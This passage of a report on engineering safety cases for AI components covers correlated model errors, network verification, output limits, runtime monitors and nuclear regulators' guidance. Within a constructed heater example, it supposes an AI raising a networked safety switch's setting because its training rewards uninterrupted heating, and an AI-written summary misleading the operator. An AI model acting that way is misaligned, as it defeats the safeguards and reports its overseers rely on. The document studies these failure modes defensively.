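Suppose an operator has a second model answer every question and investigates whenever the two disagree. On Helm, when both models are wrong, the operator would catch 67% of the errors if the models picked their wrong answers at random, but catches only 40% at the measured rate of agreement. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, so comparing those two would have caught almost none of these errors.

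Models agreed more when they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were more accurate. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in a model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement, compared with 2.2 for sharing a company. On HuggingFace, the company mattered more than accuracy. Choosing a different developer therefore helps somewhat, but the most capable models, which an operator would most like to use, tend to make the same mistakes. Ashmore and colleagues cite a 2006 study of more than 36,000 conventional programs, which similarly found that combining versions helped less as the versions became more reliable.

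Choosing wrong answers at random is a fairly weak baseline, because some wrong answers are tempting and people who had never met would often choose them too. A mistake in the answer key would also make accurate models look more alike than they are, because two models that both know the right answer would count as sharing an error. However, Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they had 20 models rate how well the CV and job description matched in 1,800 pairs and compared the results with human ratings.

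*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. This newer result needs more caution because the measure subtracts the same outcome from each forecast, which produces part of the correlation. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any information. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

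Developers often use one model to check another, so shared errors affect safeguards as well as backups. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and found that the judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The low cost of AI-written code has also revived interest in having several versions of a program vote on the output, according to Shape of Code. If one language model writes all the versions, they may well have more in common than versions written by 27 students.

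Even a single component's failures may not be independent of each other. Burton gives the example of a requirement that the system detect each pedestrian within a certain number of consecutive pictures. If a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in each picture, and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses a pedestrian five times in a row is one in ten billion. But the five pictures show the same person, and if the detector misses her in the first because of her black coat, it may well miss her in all of them.

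### Where proof is possible

For some networks, engineers can prove that no input in a given range leads to a forbidden output, instead of testing a sample of inputs. A simple example is a network with one input, x, between 0 and 1, and two units. The units compute 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x and replace negative results with zero. The output is the sum of the two results. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

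Each unit can produce anything from 0 to 1, so a first estimate puts the sum between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. The engineer then splits the range of x in half. When x is at most 0.5, the first unit always gives 0 and the second gives at most 1, so the sum is at most 1. When x is at least 0.5, the second unit always gives 0 and the first gives at most 1, so the sum is again at most 1. Together, the two cases prove the claim for infinitely many inputs.

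Verification programs do the same with larger networks and cleverer estimates. The best-known test cases are the ACAS Xu networks, which issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 45 networks. Each has 300 units, about 13,000 weights, five inputs for the positions and movements of the aircraft, and five possible advisories. The researchers who first verified the networks wrote down ten properties. A property might require that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which gives 186 problems.

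With 300 units that can each be on or off, a program might have to check as many as 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. In practice, good estimates rule out most of them. The first attempts took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition limited each problem to 116 seconds, so a program could attempt all 186 in six hours. An engineer who retrains such a network can therefore repeat the proofs overnight, which helps considerably in meeting the constancy premise.

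ACAS Xu is the strongest counterexample to the difficulties described so far. When the engineers can prove a property, they don't need a list of failures, a failure rate or a second network for that property.

The methods now reach well beyond ACAS Xu. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, ranked seven programs, and the following year's report ranked 13. The best of the 13, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 by finding an input that broke the rule. The largest network had 138 million weights. Both reports still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

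The main difficulty is stating what the programs have to prove. The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network are physical quantities, so an engineer can write "close ahead and approaching" as a range of numbers, but nobody can write "there is a pedestrian in the road" as a range of pixel values. For images, the programs therefore usually try to prove that small changes to one particular picture do not change the network's answer. This is useful against noise and tampering, but the proof does not apply to the next picture the network receives.

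Even this limited property often cannot be proved. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained specifically to resist such changes. One network classified 84% of a standard set of small colour photographs correctly. For 66% of the photographs, the program could also prove that the answer stayed correct when any pixel changed by up to 2 of 255 steps. A second network of the same design classified 57% correctly, and the program could prove that the answer stayed correct for 35% with changes of up to 8 steps. Across six networks of this kind, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts ran out of time after 1,000 seconds.

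The language problems in the competition involve a similar compromise. In one of them, a language model turns a sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human. The programs verify the small network, which has about 4,000 weights, but not the language model. If the language model represents a sentence badly, the system can therefore give the wrong answer even when the small network has passed verification.

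Verification programs have bugs too. Eight of the 13 programs in the 2026 competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no similarly simple way to check a program's claim that it has found a proof. They would like future programs to produce proofs that others can check. The need for such proofs may become more pressing, since Claude Code, an AI programming tool, largely built the second-place program over two months.

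Even a correct proof covers only the network itself, and only the properties someone thought to specify. Suppose Boeing had proved that MCAS pushed the nose down whenever the measured angle of attack was too high, and never otherwise. The proof would have been valid on both fatal flights, because the faulty sensor's reading was high.

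## Limiting what an AI can command instead of listing how it fails

An engineer may know exactly which commands an AI system can send, even if they cannot list its failures, measure how often they happen or prove what its network computes. For example, software that controls a heater can only set the heater's power, however it arrives at the setting. The engineer can then assume that the AI could send any command its connection allows, in any order, and check whether any such sequence crosses the harm limit.

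The output limit is the full set of commands that an AI system's connection to the world lets through, whatever the AI computes. For example, if a heating element cannot draw more than 200 kilowatts, no software can make it draw more. A rule inside the AI's own program that rejects higher settings does not provide such a limit, because the fault that produces a bad command may also disable the rule. For an AI agent with open-ended tools, it may be impossible to list the commands that can get through.

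*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) describes a learned controller from the chemical industry, with limited inputs and outputs, that controlled the level of a tank where a conventional controller was inadequate. Bye suggests restricting such controllers in this way, testing them for their intended use, and relying on backup safety systems in case they fail. If the output limit is tight enough, the engineer may not need the backup.

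### The reachable set

The state of a system is what an engineer has to know about it now to predict how it will respond to commands, such as the temperature of a tank or the position and speed of an aircraft. The reachable set, R, contains every state that the system can get into from its permitted starting states, under any sequence of commands within the output limit. If U is the set of unsafe states, the argument requires that

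R ∩ U = ∅

which means that no state belongs to both sets.

*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) points out that R is usually too hard to calculate exactly. Engineers instead calculate a larger set that is certain to contain R. If the larger set includes no unsafe state, neither does R. If it does include one, the result is inconclusive, because that state may lie outside R.

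If a verification program can prove bounds on a network's commands, the engineer doesn't have to assume that the network could give any command at any time. The method in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) divides the states into small cells, proves a bound on the network's commands in each cell, and assumes that the network may give any command within that bound. This can make the reachable set much smaller. However, the bounds hold only for the verified network, whereas a hardware limit holds for any network.

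### A vessel that an AI heats

In this constructed example, an AI sets the power of a heater, from 0 to 200 kW, on a vessel that holds 1,000 kg of fluid. Heating the fluid by 1 °C takes 4,200 kJ (4.2 kJ per kilogram). The fluid starts at 80 °C and must not exceed 95 °C.

temperature rise per second = (heater power − heat loss) ÷ 4,200

Suppose first that the vessel has no insulation and loses 3 kW for every degree by which it is warmer than the room, which is at 20 °C. By the same sum as for the aquarium, at full power it settles at

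20 + 200 ÷ 3 = 86.7 °C

No sequence of commands the AI could send would make the fluid hotter at any moment than full power throughout, so the engineer has to check only that one. The analysis alone is enough, and it holds whether the AI is badly trained, broken or under an intruder's control.

Control engineers call a range of states invariant if a system that starts inside it stays inside it. Here the range from 20 to 86.7 °C is invariant whatever the AI does. The argument would fail if the fluid also had to stay above 60 °C, because the AI could turn the heater off and the fluid would cool to that temperature in about nine and a half minutes.

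The result depends heavily on the heat loss. If the vessel lost less than 2.67 kW per degree, only 11% below the assumed figure, full power would heat the fluid above 95 °C. Someone may well want to reduce the loss, because holding the fluid at 80 °C without insulation takes 180 kW, or about 1.6 million kilowatt-hours a year.

Suppose the owner insulates the vessel so well that it loses almost no heat. At full power the fluid now gains 0.048 °C a second and reaches 95 °C in 315 seconds. A smaller heater would take longer but would also reach 95 °C eventually, so limiting the power is no longer enough.

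The owner therefore adds a switch, independent of the AI, that cuts the power at 88 °C. With the element at full power, the switch trips after 168 seconds. If heat keeps entering the fluid for another 20 seconds, because the thermometer lags and the element stays hot, the fluid warms by one more degree and stops near 89 °C. It would take a delay of 147 seconds for the fluid to reach the limit.

### How the argument can fail

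If the analysis assumes the AI could issue any possible command, it meets the coverage premise for the AI's own failures. The other four premises still have to hold, and small changes to the insulated vessel can make them false.

The owner might save money by connecting the switch to the AI's thermometer, but then the independence premise would fail. If that thermometer sticks at 79 °C, the AI keeps heating, which is the right response to the reading, and the switch never trips. The fluid passes 95 °C in a little over five minutes.

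It also fails if the owner puts the switch on the plant's computer network so that staff can adjust it from their desks. The AI may then be able to set the switch to 98 °C. The output limit includes every command that gets through, even one nobody intended. The AI wouldn't need to be malicious to raise the setting, since doing so would improve its score if its training rewarded uninterrupted heating. Bye asks whether an apparently confined system has such hidden links. A switch that sends readings to the network but cannot receive commands from it would prevent this.

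Rapid cycling can cause harm that the temperature limit does not cover. Suppose the AI turns the heater fully on and off once every second. The fluid stays well below 95 °C, but the repeated heating and cooling may crack the element or its welds. The switching also wears out the relay that connects the power. A relay built for a million operations (an invented figure) would reach that number in less than 12 days, and a worn relay can weld shut. If the safety switch works through the same relay, it can no longer cut the power. The engineer could tighten the output limit by setting a minimum time between commands.

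In another version, the owner leaves out the switch and relies on an operator to cut the power at 88 °C. The operator seems to have enough time, 147 seconds less the 20-second delay, but she has no reason to act if she reads the temperature from a summary that the AI writes and the summary gives 82 °C. Bye notes that people can trust a system that gives wrong answers and distrust one that is always right. He also doubts that people remain able to intervene after long periods of only monitoring. A separate thermometer with its own alarm would help with the misleading summary, but not with lost skills.

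Finally, an update might let the AI open the drain valve. Less fluid heats up faster, and with less than about 136 kg in the vessel, the temperature rises by more than 7 °C during the 20-second delay. The fluid then goes past 95 °C even though the switch still trips at 88 °C. The order of commands now matters, because draining before heating is far more dangerous than heating before draining. The constancy premise has failed, even though the heater and the switch are unchanged.

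The propagation premise also has a weak point, because the calculation treats the fluid as the same temperature throughout. Without stirring, the fluid near the element could pass 95 °C while a thermometer on the far side still read 85 °C.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

The switch on the vessel only has to cut the power, but many systems cannot simply stop. An aircraft, for example, still needs something to fly it. In runtime assurance, a simple checker monitors the system while it runs and hands control to a trusted controller before the AI's commands can do harm. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture.

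ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021) describes how to do this for aircraft that contain software nobody can certify by the usual methods. ASTM is a standards organisation. Its design puts four trusted parts around the untrusted software:

- an input manager, which checks the sensor data;
- a safety monitor, which looks for misbehaviour;
- a recovery function, which brings the aircraft to a safe state or keeps it there;
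- a switch, which determines whose commands get through.

The designer sets a hard bound that the aircraft must never cross and a trigger threshold inside it, like the 95 °C and 88 °C on the vessel. The standard's 2017 edition explains how to calculate the gap between them. The designer adds up the time needed to process the sensor data, decide, start the recovery and complete it, and may add a safety buffer.

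An output limit is enough by itself only if the system stays safe under every permitted sequence of commands. Runtime assurance can work even when that isn't the case, because it only requires the system to stay within the range from which the trusted controller can recover.

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, consider a plant where AI takes over from an existing controller, which stays on as the backup. If the plant has no separate safety system, the owner has to show three things:

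1. The monitor detects trouble and transfers control before the plant becomes unsafe.
2. The old controller can keep the plant safe from the state in which it takes over.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

They point out that feasibility depends on how fast the process changes, and the vessel allows a couple of minutes. If the plant already has an independent safety system, they regard the AI mainly as a reliability problem, because bad commands would shut the plant down too often but would not make it dangerous.

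The AI is a black box in this argument, so Winther and Fredriksen would even let it keep learning while it runs the plant. The 2021 ASTM standard likewise allows upgrades to the untrusted software after certification. This is a considerable advantage because retraining a network invalidates most other evidence about it.

The AI's behaviour still affects the risk, because it determines how often the safeguard has to work. Suppose that the switch on the insulated vessel fails once in 10,000 demands. If the AI heats the fluid to 88 °C once a year and does not stop there, the fluid overheats about once in 10,000 years. If a retrained AI does this once an hour, the fluid overheats about once every 14 months, even though the switch is just as reliable. The owner therefore has to limit or monitor the number of demands on the switch. ASTM's 2017 edition suggests treating repeated recoveries in one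 flight as a possible sign that the untrusted software is not working properly.

The checker also has to be simpler than the AI, or at least fail differently. For a vessel, a thermometer is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, want engineers to treat AI components as untrusted and guard them from outside, but accept that a guard may itself need AI if it has to recognise objects. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours combining different algorithms or types of sensor. The evidence on correlated errors suggests that a second network would be a much weaker guard than a thermometer. Proposals for monitoring AI in nuclear plants face the same problem.

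### Tests on a pendulum and a fighter jet

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested runtime assurance on a neural network that balanced a pendulum upright at the end of a rotating arm. The network had 769 parameters and ran on the same chip as the trusted software, but in a separate virtual machine with no direct access to the sensors or the motor. The trusted software sent it the measurements, read its output and decided whether to use it.

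The monitor calculated a number from the two angles and their speeds. The number is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the researchers estimate a simple conventional controller can recover. At 1, the monitor switched control to that controller, and it switched back to the network only when the number had fallen below 0.1. Without this gap, control might have switched back and forth many times a second. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes another solution, which returns control only after the untrusted controller's commands have been safe for a fixed number of control periods.

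In the test that Nesti and colleagues illustrate, a push disturbed the pendulum and the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to a simple conventional controller, which restored the balance, and the network then took over again. The switching rule depends only on that controller and the physics of the pendulum, so it would not have to change if the researchers retrained the network.

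The controller had to act every 4 milliseconds, and in 10,000 measurements, sending data to the network and getting a command back took up to 3.98 milliseconds. One bad command could also, in principle, move the pendulum from inside the region to a state beyond recovery before the next check, so a full guarantee requires the monitor to predict the next state. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because computing time was short and their estimate of the region was cautious, and they never saw such a jump. This was probably reasonable for a pendulum, but part of the safety claim therefore rests on tests of the network.

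Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a related method on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. The aircraft can fly under an AI pilot, but in these tests the system supervised a human. It repeatedly calculated what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees. If the turn would stay comfortably inside all the limits, the pilot had full control. As the margin shrank, the system mixed in more of the backup's command:

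command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−β × margin)

β is a constant that the designers choose. When β × margin is 3, the backup contributes 5% of the command. At 1 it contributes 37%, and at zero margin it has full control.

The pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Singletary and colleagues report that the system completed all 14 test points over five flights. In one test, the aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet although the pilot tried to fly through both limits. In another, it flew along the edge of a forbidden area while the pilot tried to turn into it.

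The g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The system kept its commands within the limits but used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds, and the real aircraft overshot them. This was a small failure of the propagation premise, and a safety margin on the commands could have absorbed the overshoot. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the backup.

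By the formula for failure-free trials, 14 successes rule out only failure rates above about one in five. The case for the system therefore rests mainly on the mathematics, which assumes that the model of the aircraft is accurate. Singletary heads a company developing this kind of technology, so an independent trial with an AI pilot would be valuable.

### What a tight limit costs

A limit blocks useful commands along with dangerous ones. Suppose that the owner of the insulated vessel considers a smaller heater, to allow more time to react:

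| Heater | Time to warm a fresh batch from 20 to 80 °C | Time from 80 to 95 °C at full power |
|---|---|---|
| 200 kW | 21 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 50 kW | 1 hour 24 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 20 kW | 3 hours 30 minutes | 53 minutes |

Each extra minute allowed for reacting adds four minutes to every batch. With a switch, the owner can keep the large heater, but the 88 °C setting rules out any recipe that needs 90 °C. The owner could raise the setting to 93 °C, but the fluid's temperature would then stop rising near 94 °C, leaving only a degree of margin for errors in the thermometer or in the estimate of the delay.

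Doing without a switch also costs money. The uninsulated vessel was safe because it lost so much heat. Replacing that heat to hold the fluid at 80 °C would cost about $158,000 a year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, enough to buy a very good switch.

With runtime assurance, the less engineers know about which states the trusted controller can recover from, the more the monitor restricts the AI. If they can prove recovery only from a small region, the monitor has to take over early, even when the AI's plan is sound. On the F-16, the system began to intervene well above the altitude floor. Similarly, Winther and Fredriksen note that a monitor that checks the AI's commands will reject one that breaks its rules, even if it is better than anything the conventional controller would do. They add that monitoring the state of the plant gives the AI more freedom, because the monitor can wait until the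 last safe moment to intervene.

Better analysis can recover some of this lost performance. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, recalculate the recoverable region for current conditions while a mobile robot is running, and choose among several trusted controllers. They report that the robot stayed safe when they introduced faults. But the more complicated the monitor, the harder it is to show that it is correct.

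In a few cases, engineers can remove only the wrong outputs. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* for simplified aircraft collision-avoidance systems, in which a very large table gives the correct advice for every point on a grid of inputs. They trained networks to reproduce the table and compared the answers at every grid point. Wherever a network was wrong, they stored the correct answer in a small lookup table that overrides the network at that point. The best designs needed corrections for at most 3% of the points, and for horizontal manoeuvres the result was nearly a thousand times smaller than the original table.

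This method keeps all correct advice and lists every failure on the grid. It does not check states between grid points, and it works only because somebody had already calculated the right answer for every grid point.

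## AI in nuclear plants: what regulators ask for

Nuclear operators rarely have a set of known correct answers for the work they want AI to do. They mostly use it, or plan to use it, for handling documents, inspecting components and sorting waste rather than controlling reactors. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports only limited examples of AI in operation at nuclear sites, particularly in support of safety functions.

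In this kind of work, someone can usually check the AI's answer before anyone acts on it, but a wrong answer can still do harm later. If an AI misses a crack in an X-ray image of a weld and nobody looks again, the weld goes into service cracked, which weakens any leak-before-break argument that relies on good inspection.

### What three regulators agreed

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), ONR and the NRC set out shared principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and if one of the three accepts a use of AI, the other two do not have to. It sorts uses of AI by how much a failure would matter and how much the AI does without people:

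| | People decide, with the AI's help | The AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure could significantly affect safety | People must verify the output thoroughly before using it (for example, AI that helps to design safety systems) | The AI must work properly, or more robust systems must cope when it fails (for example, AI-optimised control and protection) |
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Operators may have more freedom to use AI | Operators must keep the AI maintained, and have less time to correct its faults |

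A use can be put in the wrong row without anyone noticing. In the regulators' example, an AI studies maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often, and each stop may shut down the reactor. If the protection system fails once in 100,000 demands and demands rise from one to four a year, the chance of a failed shutdown rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 25,000 a year, even though the protection system itself hasn't changed.

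CNSC, ONR and NRC state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. Their statement is a little too strong, since enough suitable trials can support a modest claim about the failure probability of a model that doesn't change. But the regulators doubt that testing alone can provide significant assurance.

Where the AI's performance is uncertain, the regulators therefore suggest considering whether people could tolerate the consequences of a failure, or whether another independent and sufficiently reliable system could manage them. The aquarium owner had the same two options. Conventional equipment can also limit the AI's outputs, so that trust is placed in the equipment rather than the AI. For some uses, the regulators think the consequences may be too severe for an operator to justify using AI at all.

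### A robot arm in a glovebox

CNSC, ONR and NRC give the glovebox as an example of a place where AI failure might be tolerable. A glovebox is a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves that technicians use to handle radioactive material inside. If a robot did this work instead, the risk of it damaging the box might be negligible compared with the benefit of a lower radiation dose to the technicians.

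British regulators had already examined such a robot in a regulatory sandbox, where regulators and companies work through a possible use before anyone asks for permission. *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, a 2023 report by ONR and the Environment Agency, presents the findings but does not state formal regulatory positions. The participants thought the key change for an autonomous robot was to replace the glovebox with an enclosure that could withstand every force the arm might exert in a fault. They also discussed making the arm weaker, or designing the equipment so the arm could not hit the walls.

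Suppose the arm can push with 800 newtons, roughly the weight of an 80 kg person, and the wall can withstand only 500. The designer can strengthen the wall or fit smaller motors, and either way nobody has to predict what the AI will do. The bounding case should also account for impacts and tools, because a moving arm can hit the wall harder than it can push, and a tool in its grip can concentrate the force on one point.

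A strong wall also limits only one kind of harm. Participants asked whether the robot might be strong enough to change the form of the material, or might bring in something that slows neutrons, either of which could help start a nuclear chain reaction. The wall would not prevent such a reaction, but restricting the amount of material in the box might.

The pilot's general advice was to assume that the AI fails whenever the consequences could be significant, by setting its failure probability to 1. The NRC's reviewers use the same device for reactor software. ONR and Environment Agency also recommend the following:

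- The system should go into a safe state automatically and leave people enough time to decide what to do next.
- The operator should carry out a separate hazard analysis for each way of using the AI, including indirect effects such as staff losing their skills.
- A different kind of monitoring system should look for drift in the AI's behaviour. For example, it could watch for more radioactive waste than expected.

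An analyst who sets the probability of failure to 1 still has to decide how the system fails. A robotic arm might stop suddenly, or it might keep working while it slowly wears through a seal. The second failure may do more harm, and a safe state that begins when the arm stops would not help with it.

The pilot listed conventional equipment and other AI systems as possible sources of diversity. Evidence that language models share many of their mistakes suggests that other AI systems are the weaker source. The participants were stricter about AI that keeps learning while in use. They thought operators were unlikely to be able to justify it for any safety role.

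### When analysis of the consequences is enough

ONR later commissioned two reports from Adelard, a safety consultancy that had helped with the pilot. In Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), an operator can argue for an AI component in three ways:

1. Whatever the AI does, it will not cause a hazard.
2. The AI could cause a hazard, but other equipment or people will prevent it.
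3. The AI could cause a hazard, but using it removes or reduces greater risks.

The first argument needs no separate safeguard, but it does need a firm output limit, set by the design of the AI component, by conventional software or by a physical constraint. Adelard thinks that this is feasible only for simple outputs or physically constrained systems. The requirements for different uses look roughly like this:

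| Use of AI | When analysis is enough | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Finding trends in plant records | The AI cannot affect safety functions, even through its advice to operators | Operators have to check the advice |
| Adjusting control settings | Every permitted combination of settings is safe | Conventional monitors have to detect trouble and step in |
| Moving a robot around | The robot is confined to an area where it can do no harm | Monitors have to limit where it goes and what it does |

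An analyst who checks each setting separately would miss unsafe combinations. For example, a coolant flow of 10 litres a second and a heater setting of 100 kW may each be safe alone but unsafe together.

Even with a complete argument of this kind, the operator may not be allowed to use the AI. UK operators have to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which includes comparing the AI with the alternatives. Adelard points out that if every permitted output is safe, a random number generator would be just as safe as the AI. The operator therefore also has to show that the AI does the job better than conventional equipment would. This goes further than the harm limit, which only requires the worst case to be acceptable.

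The third argument often depends on the failure rate too. Suppose that technicians receive a combined dose of 1 millisievert a month when they do a job by hand, and 3 millisieverts each time they free a jammed robot. A robot that jams every two months would raise their dose to 1.5 millisieverts a month, and it would have to jam less than once every three months to lower it. An operator can measure a rate like that in an ordinary trial without radioactive material. If the benefit depended on the robot causing a serious accident less than once in a million years, no trial would be long enough to confirm it.

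### Monitors, and who takes over

Most uses need the second argument. For these, Adelard describes an architecture in which monitors check the AI and intervene when necessary, much like runtime assurance systems for aircraft. Adelard distinguishes normal operating conditions, the conditions in which the system is safe, and the conditions in which the AI is known to work well. Normal operating conditions should fall within both of the other sets.

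For example, suppose that an AI controls the flow of river water that cools a tank of radioactive liquid. The liquid is normally at 30–40 °C and must stay below 60 °C. The developers have tested the AI with river water between 5 and 20 °C. There are then several ways to recover from a problem:

- A pump slows down for a minute and the liquid reaches 42 °C. This is still safe, and the river water is still at a temperature that the developers tested, so the AI may bring the liquid back by itself.
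- In a heatwave, the river reaches 23 °C. The liquid is only at 38 °C, but nobody knows how well the AI works with such warm water. A monitor should hand over control before the tank gets into trouble.
- The liquid reaches 50 °C. A monitor should open the cooling valve fully, whatever the AI is doing and whatever the reason.

The last monitor is the most dependable because it needs only a thermometer. A monitor for familiar conditions is much harder to build when the AI's input is a picture. "Good enough light" is difficult to define, so Adelard suggests that the operator might install more lamps and monitor the light level instead. It advises against relying heavily on software that tries to recognise unfamiliar inputs. It also warns that an AI's own confidence score is not a probability, so an engineer cannot conclude that an AI reporting 99% confidence will be wrong once in a hundred times.

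The AI may also behave unexpectedly even in familiar conditions. For example, it may work at 12 and 14 °C but not at 13 °C, so a good test record does not remove the need for the monitor at 50 °C.

Someone or something also has to take over from the AI. Winther and Fredriksen considered plants that keep an older controller as the backup. Adelard expects that this will often be impossible, because operators choose AI for jobs that conventional software cannot do. It expects that a person will usually have to take over instead. An operator who relies on a person makes the same kind of assumption that Boeing made about pilots, and needs evidence that it is true.

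### Failures that nobody notices

The companion report, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), rates the risk of using AI by how much a failure would affect safety functions and whether anyone would notice it:

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures are undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

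Adelard leaves out how often the AI fails because this may be too hard to determine. The table is therefore a form of postulated-failure analysis, with detection added. Adding detection makes sense because people will soon notice an impossible reading but may miss plausible wrong readings for months.

However, people can notice a failure without being able to contain it. On the 737 MAX, the crews could tell within seconds that something was wrong, but two of the three could not recover. Under this table, such a failure would count as detectable and be rated "medium". Adelard lists the ability to control a failure among the further factors to consider, but an operator who used only the table would miss that factor.

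Placing an AI in the "no effect" column also requires its own argument, because even an AI with no safety role may raise so many false alarms that operators stop paying attention, or cause extra shutdowns, like the AI that cut turbine maintenance. Adelard asks for a tangible argument that the AI does not interfere with safety functions.

Adelard recommends introducing AI in stages, beginning with uses that pose minimal safety risk, such as predicting when parts need maintenance. The next stage would be AI whose failures other equipment can contain, such as an AI that can shut down a process, with a conventional system or an operator as backup. AI that is difficult to monitor would have to wait, unless its failures do little harm or there is a safe state to fall back on. For safety-critical uses, an operator would have to accept some wrong answers from the AI and argue that the benefits outweigh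 them. Adelard thinks the strict limits needed for these uses might remove any advantage over conventional equipment.

### Sorting waste with a camera

The 2026 sandbox covered waste sorting, among other uses. Old nuclear sites contain mixed waste, and workers have to separate intermediate-level items from low-level ones, which are less radioactive and can go to a simpler disposal site. Workers now search the waste for particular items and check them with a gamma detector. According to ONR, this process has sent no waste to the wrong place. The developers want an AI with a camera to take over the visual search to speed up the work. A gamma detector that does not use AI would then check the items the AI picks out.

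One of the two ways the AI can be wrong is by picking out a harmless item. The gamma detector then finds little radiation and a worker puts the item back, which takes some time. The detector is a good check because it measures radiation, not appearance, so whatever caused an error with the camera is unlikely to cause one with the detector.

The gamma detector checks only the items the AI picks out, so it cannot catch an intermediate-level item that the AI misses. That item stays with the low-level waste. It may then go into the wrong container and on to a disposal site not meant for it, and it may expose workers on the way to more radiation than they expect.

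The developers report that the AI's detection performance is about 80%. Suppose this means that it finds 80% of intermediate-level items, and that a load contains 50 of them (an invented number). The AI finds 40 and misses 10. The gamma detector is a diverse check, but it measures only the items the AI flags. Even a perfect detector would confirm the 40 and never measure the 10, so the independence premise fails for missed items.

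ONR describes the system as part of a defence in depth, in which several independent protections would have to fail before any harm occurred, but it does not name one that would catch a missed item. One possibility is to scan everything the AI leaves behind with a second gamma detector. If that detector caught 99% of the missed items, about one item in every ten loads would still get through. Dense waste could make a small radioactive item harder to detect, so the operator would have to test the detector with realistic loads.

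The remaining harm depends on what the missed item is and where it ends up. One slightly too radioactive glove among tonnes of low-level waste may do no measurable harm, but a small, strong source could seriously expose someone who handles it. An analyst cannot compare the consequence with a harm limit without a figure for the worst item the waste could contain. Someone must also set that limit. The developers aim to match the present record of no errors, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many items workers have sorted. If they had sorted 300 intermediate-level items correctly, this would rule out only error rates above about 1%.

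ONR found no fundamental reason why this use, or the others in the sandbox, would be incompatible with British regulation. Its report is not a formal regulatory position, however, and leaves the outcome to the detailed design. It also names several gaps, for all the uses together:

- When the requirements for a system are incomplete, a risk assessment has no clear reference point. For the sorter, "find the intermediate-level items" would be incomplete without a limit on how many it may miss.
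- There is often little real-world data for comparing AI with the alternatives.
- Operators need a rule for deciding which changes to the AI or its surroundings require new tests.
- The nuclear industry has few people who can judge an AI system that a contractor offers.

ONR suggests that operators begin with strict controls, count the AI's mistakes and relax the controls if the results justify it. This is sensible, but counting misses is much more work than counting false alarms. The gamma detector reveals a false alarm as soon as it measures the item, but to find the misses, someone has to check all the waste the AI passed over. To show that the AI misses fewer than one intermediate-level item in 1,000, the operator would need about 3,000 such items without a miss. If a load of 10,000 items contains 50 intermediate-level ones, the operator would have to sort 600,000 items and check every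 one by other means, and would save no labour until the count was finished.

There will be pressure to finish early. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which owns many of the old nuclear sites, estimates that autonomous sorting could save more than £400 million.

The sandbox's weld inspection case has the same weak point. An AI sorts X-ray images of welds, and a radiographer reviews all those it flags for serious defects but only a sample of those it clears. If the sample is one in ten, the radiographer will not see about nine in ten of the defects that the AI missed. The target is the industry's current standard, a 90% probability of detection with 95% confidence. An AI could meet it by finding 29 defects out of 29, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. But the developers trained and tested their models without images of sound welds. An AI that rejected every image would pass such a test, so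 the test does not measure how well the AI recognises a sound weld.

### When AI drafts the safety analysis

Some developers want to use AI to produce the safety documents. In an American demonstration, an AI tool produced a 208-page licensing document in a day. In a report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra object that licensing is a process of establishing whether a plant is safe, not just the production of documents. Developers reply that experts review the output.

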